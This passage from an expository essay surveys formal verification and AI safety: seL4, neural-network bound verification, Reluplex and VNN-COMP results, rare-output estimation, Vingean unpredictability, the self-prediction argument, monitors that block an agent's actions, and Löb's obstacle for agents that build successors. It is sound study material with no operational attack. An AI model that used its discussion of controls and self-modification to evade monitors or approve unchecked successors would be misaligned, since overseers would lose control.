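Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make the assumptions about hardware and sensors more likely to be true, and people still have to decide what to prove. If we ask a model for a Fibonacci program with a proof that it never returns a negative number, it could give us a program that always returns 0, which satisfies that condition. We would notice this mistake immediately, but a missing condition in the 4,900 lines of seL4's abstract specification would be much harder to spot.

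The seL4 team also found many of the errors in their specification by writing the proof. The first stage alone led to about 300 changes to the abstract specification, some to correct mistakes and others only to make the proof easier. If a model does the proving, it will run into the same obstacles, and a change that makes a theorem easier to prove may also weaken the theorem. Someone who knows what the kernel is for would have to review each of those changes.

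## Neural networks with proven output ranges

People wrote every line of seL4 for a purpose, and the proof could follow those purposes. But an automatic procedure called training, rather than a person, sets the numbers inside a neural network, which are called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them little by little until the network gives good outputs on a set of examples.

A neural network is a very simple program made up of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's values by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Such a program always halts, but it is harder to understand than the Fibonacci loop. We could see in the loop that b was the next number in the sequence, but we can't tell from reading a network why one of its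 millions of weights is 0.0371.

Some bounds on a neural network's output can be proven without explaining its weights. For example, if the last step is a ReLU, the output is never negative, whatever weights training produced. Properties that relate outputs to inputs are harder to prove, such as that a small change to a photograph never changes its label.

### Intervals, lines and cases

This network has two ReLU units and takes two inputs between 0 and 1:

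```
def relu(z):
    return max(z, 0)

def net(x1, x2):
    return relu(x1 - x2) + relu(x2 - x1)
```

Interval analysis needs no widening here because the network has no loops. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1, and the output must be between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, because at most one of the differences can be positive at a time. The interval bound is looser because the analysis bounds each difference separately.

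Splitting into cases gives the exact answer, because the network is a linear formula within each case. If x1 is at least x2, the second unit gives 0 and the output is x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x2 is larger, the first unit gives 0 and the output is x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. But n units can need 2^n cases. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10^90, as many as the states of the 300-bit machine that no checker could search.

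Straight lines can avoid some of the splitting. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above (z + 1)/2, the line that joins the two ends of its graph. Using this line for both units bounds the output by

(x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and we get the right maximum without any cases.

Linear bounds aren't always exact. For example, ReLU(z) − ReLU(2z − 1) for z between −1 and 1 has a true maximum of 0.5, at z = 0.5, but intervals give a bound of 1. The line (z + 1)/2 lies above the first ReLU, and the line α(2z − 1) lies below the second for any α from 0 to 1, so the output is at most (z + 1)/2 − α(2z − 1). The best α is 1/4, which gives a bound of 0.75. Splitting once on the sign of z makes the bound exact. If z is negative, both units give 0. Otherwise the first ReLU equals z, and setting α to 1/2 gives a bound of z − (2z − 1)/2 = 0.5. The most successful tools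 today combine these steps by searching for good slopes and splitting on a unit only when the bound is still too loose.

### Why the worst case is hard

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Every known method for solving NP-complete problems takes exponential time on the hardest cases.

Proving a bound on a network's output can be as hard as proving that a logic puzzle has no solution, because a network can encode the puzzle. Suppose the puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that every clause on a list holds, and one clause is "a or b or not c". Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, with 0 for false and 1 for true. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. Each of the other clauses gets a similar term. To rule out in-between values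 such as 0.5, we add a − ReLU(2a − 1), which is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere between, and do the same for the other variables. The network outputs the sum of all these terms, which is 0 if the inputs solve the puzzle and positive otherwise. The output is therefore always positive exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

This obstacle is milder than Rice's theorem. A ReLU network has finitely many cases, and a standard procedure can settle each one, so an algorithm that checks them all would always finish, though it might take longer than anyone can wait.

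### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An earlier design stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that certified aircraft hardware might not have enough memory. Engineers trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table, and together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

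Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property. It treats the network as a set of linear equations in which each ReLU's input and output are separate variables. It applies the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints, and at first allows a ReLU's output to be wrong for its input. It corrects these mismatches one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after correcting it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to resolve the rest. If no case contains a violating input, the property holds.

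| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear" stays below a threshold | proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the proofs |
| In a similar situation, "clear" never has the worst score | proved for 1 network, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear" (two versions) | proved for 42 networks each | 11 hours |
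| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | no answer for 1 network | |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "clear" or "weak left" | violated by 1 network | 11 hours |

Checking the first property on 41 networks took Reluplex about 1.5 million case splits in total, a tiny fraction of the 2^300 possible cases for even one network. General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex, which answered eight simpler questions in at most 93 seconds each. Two of those solvers answered none of the eight with a four-hour limit.

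The violation in the last row was a real fault. The network disagreed with the lookup table, as simulations had already suggested, and the engineers planned to retrain it. The 35 violations in the second row were acceptable, and the mistake was in the property. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may not favour "clear" even when the intruder is far away.

Reluplex also rounds its numbers. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restarts from the original equations if the error is too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee soundness.

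### The 2026 verification competition

Nine years later, these questions are routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the thirteen tools in this annual contest for network verifiers answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The fastest tools needed two or three seconds for many of them. Most tools ran on graphics processors, so better algorithms account for only part of the improvement.

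The contest has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 8 teams and 16 sets of questions in the main track. In 2026 the track had 24 sets, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the track's 3,373 questions. The α in its name refers to the adjustable slopes. The table gives its results on some of the sets.

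| Networks | Parameters in each | Proved | Violation found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

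Each image property requires the label to stay the same when each pixel of one particular image changes by no more than a set limit. VGG-16 is the largest network in the contest, and its properties range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Size isn't the main difficulty, because most units stay on or stay off within a small enough region around one image and need no splitting. No tool proved any property for the much smaller traffic-sign networks.

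Other sets have more varied properties. Some require a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part to give a value in the expected range. Others require a network that plans power flows to nearly satisfy the limits on each line and generator, or a controller to bring a simulated drone back to a stable state.

### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks because their attention layers compute weighted averages whose weights depend on the input. Suppose a layer averages two values, both equal to 5, with weights p and 1 − p, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. The result is always 5, but interval arithmetic bounds each weight separately and gives a range of 0 to 10.

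The contest's two vision transformers have only two and three layers, respectively. Their designers made them shallow and narrow and replaced layer normalization, a standard operation, with one that is easier to analyze. In the properties to be proved, each pixel can change by at most 1/255 of its range. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties within 100 seconds each. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200, but it gave ten incorrect answers on other sets, and this set is unlikely to expose false proofs because the designers had removed most images with known violations. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as either transformer.

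The contest also includes a set of 21 problems about image generators, some of which have transformer layers. The networks in this set have up to 68 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the problems. However, each generator takes only five numbers as input, so far less can vary than in a photograph or a page of text.

### Training networks for proof

The seL4 team changed its design to make proofs easier, and network designers can similarly train for tight bounds as well as correct answers. A theoretical result supports this approach. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that even simple intervals would suffice for a suitably built imitation of any network, although the imitation might be exponentially large.

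In practice, networks trained this way are less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one that classifies small photographs and labels 83.5 per cent of test images correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the images, a verifier could prove that the label is correct and stays correct when each pixel changes by up to 2/255. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255 was correct on 57.2 per cent and provably stable on 35.5 per cent. Widening the first network raised its accuracy to 85.4 per cent but lowered the provable share to 60.3 per cent, and the verifier ran out of time on one image in seven.

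### Errors in the verifiers

Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organizers marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool had 955 such answers, because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. The fourth-placed tool had 94. Even α,β-CROWN had one, on a set of questions with deliberately hidden violations. Another set of questions consists of 100 logic puzzles turned into networks, as in the construction above, so that the organizers know every answer in advance.

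One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs near the extremes and, if it finds no violation, reports that the property holds. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". Two of its answers on the image generators were wrong.

Rounding also causes disagreements. The organizers confirm a violation by running the network on the suggested input, but near the boundary the result can depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers. They hope to eventually require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, much as the proposed add-on to Linux's eBPF verifier does.

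AI systems can now write such tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the second-place entrant, vibecheck, in two months with the coding tool Claude Code. It answered 3,108 questions in the main track, and the organizers found no errors.

### Compact proofs from explanations

These verifiers don't use any explanation of how a network works. In the Fibonacci program, noticing that b² − ab − a² changes only in sign gave us a short proof that we couldn't get from intervals. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a network has learned, and *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tests whether such knowledge shortens proofs.

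"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" compares 102 ways of proving a lower bound on the accuracy of each of 151 one-layer transformers trained to return the largest number in a short list. The simplest way is to run the network on every possible list. There are 64^4 (about 17 million) lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and more than 10^36 lists of twenty.

The networks had learned to give more attention to larger numbers and to copy the number that received the most attention. A proof can use this by grouping the lists, for example by their largest number, their last number and the strongest competitor to the largest, which makes at most 64^3, or 262,144, groups. Within each group, the proof uses the worst case for the remaining numbers. This makes the proof shorter, but the bound falls below the true accuracy because if the proof can't rule out an error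 on one list, every list in that group counts as a failure.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a general scheme in which a verifier program takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a worst-case bound on the network's performance. The bound is still valid if the explanation is false, but it is weak. The strength of the bound therefore measures how good the explanation is, and Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

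The main obstacle was "structureless errors". An explanation describes the network's weights only approximately, and the remaining errors have no pattern. Suppose 100 of these errors each shift a score by up to 0.01 in either direction. If they are independent, they will typically add up to about 0.1 or less, but a proof has to cover the case where they all shift the score the same way, for a total of 1. These allowances accumulate from one part of the network to the next.

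Later work extended the method to transformers that do modular addition (adding as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2) and related operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that these proofs gave meaningful bounds, and that more detailed explanations again gave better ones. The main bottleneck for larger models, according to the paper, is that each proof has to be written by hand. It proposes starting from a crosscoder, a tool that describes several layers of a network using one shared set of features, so that a proof wouldn't need a new set for each layer.

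### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way to get past structureless errors is to settle for estimates of typical behaviour. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied such estimates in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Given a small language model and an exact description of how its inputs are chosen, they asked how often the model's first choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) would be a particular token.

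The tokens tested had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The correct probabilities came from running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, but the methods under test could run it only 65,536 times. With that many runs, ordinary sampling would have less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing an output with a probability of one in ten million even once.

Importance sampling makes the inputs that lead to a rare output more common, then corrects the estimate for this. Suppose one input in a million begins with a certain token, and a tenth of those inputs, and no others, produce the output. The true probability is then one in ten million. If we sample 10,000 inputs and start half of them with that token, we should see the output about 500 times. We made the token 500,000 times too common, so we count each occurrence as 1/500,000. The total is 0.001, and dividing by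 10,000 gives one in ten million.

The other approach extrapolates from the model's internal values on a sample of ordinary inputs to combinations of values that the sample doesn't contain. One version splits the values into parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them across inputs.

Importance sampling did better overall than extrapolation. In one comparison over eight kinds of input, including English words, Spanish words and hexadecimal digits, the two importance-sampling methods had average losses of 2.2 and 3.3 (lower is better). The better extrapolation method had 3.8, and always guessing the same probability gave 6.5. In another comparison, the losses were 3.2, 3.2, 4.9 and 6.9, in the same order.

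Both approaches can give badly wrong estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that importance sampling often fails to find any input that produces the rarest outputs, and then estimates their probability as zero. Underestimating is the dangerous error for a safety claim. Extrapolation tends to overestimate, because removing the correlation between two quantities doesn't make them independent. For example, if x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and y is x², the two are uncorrelated, but treating them as independent gives a probability of 2/9 to x = 0 and y = 1, which never occur together.

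The same work proposes splitting a rare event into stages. An event with a probability of one in a billion can be split into nine stages, each with a probability of one in ten, which a modest sample can estimate. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a related idea to longer text. They periodically use the model's internal values to identify unfinished texts that seem to be heading towards the event, and devote more of their samples to those texts. They report more efficient and reliable estimates on both small and large models.

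A perfect guide would be the probability that the event eventually happens, given the text so far. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that this is circular, because before the first token that probability is the number we are trying to estimate, so practical methods have to use rougher guides.

Wu and Hilton eventually want to use such estimates in training. A disastrous event with a probability of one in a billion may never appear in a network's training examples, so nothing in the training discourages it. With a good estimate of the probability, training could reduce it directly. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) takes a step in this direction by calculating a network's average output from its weights. The method has good guarantees only for untrained networks, whose weights are still random.

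### From scores to meaning

A label can be proven stable under small changes to the image and still be wrong. The two vision transformers in the contest classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

With text, it is also unclear what counts as a small change. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) represents a sentence as a table with a row of numbers for each word, and checks whether the result stays the same when the numbers change by at most ε. A proof covers replacing a word with any synonym whose numbers lie within that range. But words with opposite meanings often have similar numbers, because they occur in similar contexts. A medical assistant might therefore pass this test while wrongly giving the same reply to "Can I increase the dose?" and "Can I decrease the dose?"

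The sentence classifiers in the contest show how much a text property can leave out. One of them is meant to recognize when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. The designers took each such question, generated misspelled and reworded versions, and used a separate language model to turn each version into a point with 30 coordinates. They then drew the smallest box around those points and asked whether the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. A proof doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box, and a violation inside it may be a point that no sentence produces. The proof also doesn't cover the separate language model, which does most of the interpreting of the sentence.

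A language model's immediate outputs are scores for possible next tokens, so we could try to prove that the token "poison" never gets the highest score. Deleting the token from the list of choices would be easier and would give the same guarantee for a model of any size. Neither would prevent the model from spelling the word in pieces or describing how to make a poison without naming it.

Even for aircraft, a bound on the scores is only part of a safety argument. Katz and colleagues proved what advice the networks give, but not whether an aircraft that follows it avoids a collision. Sasaki's *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* describes a separate contest on questions of that kind, in which entrants analyse a network together with the physical system it controls, where each output changes the next input. They can do this because engineers have equations for how an aircraft moves. To prove that a model's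 written advice never leads to harm, we would need a similar description of what its readers will do.

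## Chess programs and agents that build successors

We can prove from a chess program's code that it makes only legal moves, even though we can't predict which moves it will make. The result of a game also depends on the opponent, and nobody has equations for a human player. We are still confident that a strong program will beat a beginner, but this confidence comes from the program's record rather than from proof.

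### Legal moves

The last step of a chess program can look like this:

```
def choose(position):
    return max(legal_moves(position), key=score)
```

The function legal_moves lists the moves that the rules allow, score rates each one, and max returns a move with the highest rating. Since max always returns an item from the list, the chosen move is legal. This is true whether score counts pieces or runs a neural network with a billion parameters, as long as it doesn't alter the list.

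The proof depends on legal_moves being correct, and the rules for castling and capturing en passant are easy to get wrong. Programmers often test such a function by counting the move sequences it generates and comparing the totals with known values. From the starting position there are 20 possible first moves, 8,902 sequences of three moves and 197,281 sequences of four. Matching these totals doesn't prove that the function has no bugs. The program's record of the board also has to match the real board. If an operator enters the opponent's move incorrectly, the program may reply with a move that is legal on its recorded board but illegal on the real one.

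### The next move

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Anyone who could predict its moves could have played at least as well by making them. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalizes this to say that, where perfect play is out of reach, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write a story about a character much more intelligent than himself.

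A commenter on that page objected that we could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. We could, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. The principle therefore concerns what someone can work out in time and without a machine. It also has exceptions within chess, since a beginner can predict the next move when a player in check has only one legal move.

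### The expected result

The Elo system rates chess players by their results. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a 400-point advantage, this is 1/(1 + 1/10), or about 0.91. Over 100 games, 91 points could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. If there are no draws and the games are independent, the stronger player will fail to win a ten-game match about once in a thousand matches.

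An 800-point advantage raises the expected score to 0.99. The formula never gives exactly 1, however large the advantage, whereas the proof about legal moves has no exceptions. The ratings also come from past games, so they are unreliable for an opponent who plays unlike previous ones. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games of Go against KataGo, a program stronger than the best human players, by exploiting a weakness that researchers had used another program to find.

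We can prove a win in some simple positions. With a king and rook against a lone king, the stronger side can force checkmate in at most 16 moves. A program can store the number of moves to checkmate for every such position and always choose a move that reduces it. The number shrinks whatever the opponent does, so the program must win. Nobody has a table like this for the whole game, so our only evidence that a program will win from the starting position is its record in past games.

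### Why the goal matters

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is better than an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. A weak player trying to predict either man's next move can only guess the move he himself thinks is best, so his guess is the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his prediction of the result. Yudkowsky compares this to riding to the airport through a city he doesn't know, with a friend driving. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive, because the friend knows the city, plans well and wants him to catch the flight.

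If we replace max with min in the chess program, it chooses the move it rates worst. Its moves are still legal, and a beginner may still be unable to predict them, but we should now expect it to lose. To predict the result, we therefore have to know both how skilled the program is and what it uses that skill to achieve.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue to show how predicting a player's moves differs from predicting the result of the game. On every turn, you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. Your forecasts of the two players' next moves are therefore identical, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to blunder. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should become more worried, because it has probably found something you missed, whereas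 the same move from RandomBlue should relieve you.

Separate probabilities for each move leave out the relation between the move and its consequences, much as separate ranges for a and b left out the relation between the terms of b² − ab − a². One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay used this point to answer another, who had said that a pinball also reaches a predictable end by an unpredictable path. The probabilities of each bounce are enough to work out where the pinball ends up, but for Kasparov we also need to know that he is trying to win.

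Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that knowing a system's goal can't replace predicting its behaviour, because of how we would learn the goal. If a goal is only a summary of what a system tends to do, as when we infer that rabbits want carrots from the fact that they eat them, then we need to predict the behaviour first. If the system acquired its goal in training, we may be wrong about what it learned. They imagine a robot trained to find a red square in a labyrinth. Given red paint, it might cover the floor, because it had learned to seek red floors. Knowing the goal would solve the problem if engineers had written it into the system, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't expect general AI to be built that way.

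Deep Blue comes close to the last case because its programmers wrote the criterion it used to choose moves. For a trained system, we have to infer the goal from its record, and we can't tell from a record of labyrinths without paint which of the two possible goals the robot has.

### The self-prediction argument

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that nobody can predict with certainty that a highly intelligent system will be safe. Unlike the argument from the halting problem, this one is meant to apply to each particular system. It concerns deliberation, the weighing of reasons for and against an action or belief. Predicting a deliberation means knowing its result before going through it. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

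1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If there is a safety predictor for a sufficiently intelligent agent, the agent can use it to predict with certainty the results of those deliberations that make unsafe behaviour more or less likely.
3. Therefore there is no such predictor.

They offer the first premise as an intuition rather than a theorem. An outsider with a perfect scan of someone's brain might be able to predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner. But the diner couldn't use the scan to learn the decision early, because working it out that way would take far more effort than deciding.

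The second premise depends on the claims that a safety predictor must be able to predict the deliberations that matter for safety, that it must be simpler than the system it applies to, and that a sufficiently intelligent agent can use any mechanism sufficiently simpler than itself.

The legal-move proof shows a gap in this argument. If the chess program could read its own code, it could prove that its choice will be legal before rating any moves, but it would still have to rate them to find out which one it will choose. If "predicting the result" includes proving a bound like this, the first premise is false. If it means knowing the exact choice, the second premise is false, because a predictor that only supplies bounds doesn't reveal the choice.

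An agent can sometimes rule out a harmful outcome without predicting its own choice, even where a defender could argue that safety depends on that choice. Suppose the choice is whether to send a harmful email, and a monitor blocks every email the agent tries to send. The agent can then be certain that no email will go out, even if it doesn't know whether it will try to send one.

The argument is stronger when an agent has the means to do harm and only its own deliberation prevents it from doing so. Even then, a bound may be enough to predict the agent's choice. Suppose an agent chooses between two options by adding up points for and against each. If interval analysis shows that the first option always gets between 5 and 15 points and the second between −10 and 4, the agent will choose the first, and it can prove this without weighing any reasons. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could reply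 that this isn't deliberation, because no reason could change the result. The first premise would then be true by definition, and designers could aim for systems that never deliberate, in this sense, about harming people. Nobody knows how to train a general AI system with that property, but the self-prediction argument doesn't show that it's impossible.

The claim that a predictor must be simpler than the system it predicts is also doubtful. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a predictor that needs more computation than the AI but isn't intelligent, and dismiss it as purely hypothetical. But such predictors already exist for small networks. Reluplex, for example, has no general intelligence and needs far more computation than the aircraft networks it checks. It is still unclear whether this can work for large systems.

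### Predictions that are only probable

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that their argument doesn't rule out probabilistic predictions, so it applies only to provable safety. Ruling out probabilistic predictions would require the premise that no agent can predict its own deliberation with high probability, which they find implausible. For example, one of them can predict fairly confidently, without much thought, that he won't have ice cream for dinner.

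They still see two obstacles to relying on probabilities. One is that the stakes are too high for a prediction without a proven margin of error, and they know of no reliable way to get such a margin for systems likely to have general intelligence. The Elo formula's 0.91, for example, is an average over opponents of a certain strength, and the formula doesn't limit how far the score could fall against someone like Pelrine.

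The other obstacle is Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem that, roughly, every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum infer that anything able to control an AI would have to be about as complex as the AI, and might be just as hard to predict. This doesn't hold for every kind of control. Schneider's monitor, which stops a program from sending messages after it has read a file, has only two states, however complex the program is. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that a thermostat can keep a room at 20°C without predicting the weather or how many people will come in.

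### Intelligence and predictability

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that their argument is one instance of a general trade-off between intelligence and predictability, but say they have no proof. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* attempts one, assuming that a more intelligent agent has a better model of its environment and that anyone predicting its actions has to capture that model. A less intelligent agent could then predict a more intelligent one only if its worse model reproduced the better one, which the essay regards as a contradiction. The less intelligent agent's model might make up for being worse by being faster, but the essay considers this unlikely because more intelligent agents will usually have been under more pressure to become fast.

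Unpredictability applies at most to a program's exact actions. As a chess program improves, its moves become harder for a weak player to predict, but the result of a game between them becomes easier to predict. The proof that its moves are legal doesn't change.

The same essay has a better argument about goals. If a system's goal differs slightly from the intended one, greater capability makes the system more likely to find actions that serve its own goal at the expense of the intended one. We therefore have to predict a more capable system's goal more precisely. For example, a weak chess program that tries to capture as many pieces as possible may win many games, because having more pieces helps. A strong program with the same goal might put off checkmate until it has captured everything, and could end up drawing games it should have won.

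### Approving a successor

Vinge's principle also applies when an agent builds a more intelligent successor or rewrites its own code. Arbital points out that the agent must approve the new design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do. The approval has to be a general statement, such as "for every move m, if the successor makes m, then m is legal".

The old proof still applies to a new version of the chess program that keeps the same choose and legal_moves functions and changes only score. It also applies to later versions that change only score, however strong they become.

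Proving that a successor is safe is harder if the successor also decides what to do by proving things. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. Before handing over to a faster agent that follows the same rule and also uses T, it has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. It can prove that the successor will take an action only if T proves the action safe. To conclude that the action is safe, it also needs the step "if T proves that the action is safe, then it is safe".

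T usually can't provide this step. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if T proves the sentence "if T proves φ, then φ", T also proves φ itself. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can't prove its own reliability about a statement unless it can already prove that statement.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and add "φ is false" to T as an axiom. The extended system can then prove that T doesn't prove φ. But if T doesn't prove φ, adding "φ is false" can't cause a contradiction, so the extended system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the extended system must be inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

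The first agent could therefore approve its successor only by proving in advance that each action the successor might take is safe. That would leave the successor nothing to work out for itself. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced a 2013 paper in which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of very similar agents, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

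One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker system. Let T1 be T with the added axiom that everything T proves is true. An agent using T1 can approve a successor that uses T. For 100 generations of successors, we could start with T100 and drop one level each time. But the last agent couldn't approve a successor like itself, and we would have to choose the number of generations at the start.

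Löb's theorem can also mislead an agent that reads proofs about itself. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) considers how an agent should respond to a proof that it will take a certain action, and concludes that both going along with the proof and being willing to defy it can lead to trouble. Suppose an agent searches without a time limit for a proof that it will jump off a bridge, and jumps if it finds one. The logic can then prove "if there is a proof that the agent jumps, the agent jumps", so by Löb's theorem it also proves that the agent jumps. The agent will eventually find that proof and jump, even though the proof gives it no reason to.

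### Ways around Löb's theorem

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that delegation is harder than approving a single action because an agent that delegates has to accept every judgement its successor might make. One remedy is to restrict which parts of its code a machine may rewrite, as with the chess program, which changed only `score`. The other remedy in the paper leaves the successor free to act but has the agents reason about which statements are assertible rather than which are true.

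Another approach changes the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to self-referring sentences and three assumptions about an agent: that it accepts the consequences of its beliefs, believes that it has the beliefs it has, and believes everything the logic proves. S5, a standard logic of knowledge, makes all three assumptions and adds that whatever the agent knows is true. The agent then knows "if I know φ, then φ" for every φ, so by Löb's theorem it knows every φ, including "0 = 1". Several other common logics of knowledge and belief also become inconsistent for agents that can reflect on themselves. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this.

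A third approach replaces proof with probability. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They say an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self, given the chance. They look for conditions under which an agent that maximizes expected utility (the probability-weighted average value of outcomes) has this trust.

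Their simplest result is about an agent that chooses a plan in advance for everything it might observe. They assume that outcomes depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, not on how it thinks. Any plan that includes self-modification then has an equivalent without it. For example, an agent that would rewrite itself to refuse all bribes could simply plan to refuse them. Self-modification is therefore never strictly better. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the agent settles everything in one enormous calculation at the start and never has to trust a later decision that it can't predict.

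An agent that decides one step at a time is more realistic, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, learns that this is its second try, and chooses again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks its other choice is green with probability p, pressing green is worth 10p dollars on average and pressing red is worth 5(1 − p). Red looks better whenever p is less than a third, so the agent can choose red both times and get only $5, which might give it good reason to rewrite itself.

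Demski and colleagues can prove that such an agent doesn't prefer to modify itself by assuming that coordination failures of this kind never occur. They call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and try to replace it with more realistic ones. They describe their results as mathematical sketches that are still far from giving practical advice. Even a finished theorem of this type would show only that an agent has no incentive to change certain properties, which might include a harmful goal.

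### Certifying programs that change themselves

In a June 2026 paper, Gumbau Mezquita considers whether an algorithm can tell in advance that a safe program will still be safe after it modifies itself. In the paper, a change rule is an algorithm that takes any program and returns its replacement. Whether a program is safe depends only on the output it returns for each input. If two programs return the same output for every input, their replacements must also return the same output as each other for every input.

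The theorem also assumes that a program that never returns anything counts as unsafe, that its replacement is unsafe too, and that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the rule preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property, which the program that never returns anything has and the safe program that becomes unsafe lacks.

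The first assumption excludes requirements like "never returns a negative number", but this isn't a serious limitation, because Rice's theorem applies to any rule that some programs satisfy and others don't.

Gumbau Mezquita draws stronger conclusions than the theorem supports. The paper's own example contradicts one of them, that no algorithm can tell whether a program known to be safe will still be safe after its next change. In the example, a program is safe if it returns something for every input, and the rule for changing it removes its answers to every input except 0. The changed program is never safe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. However, no algorithm can decide whether the current program in this example is safe.

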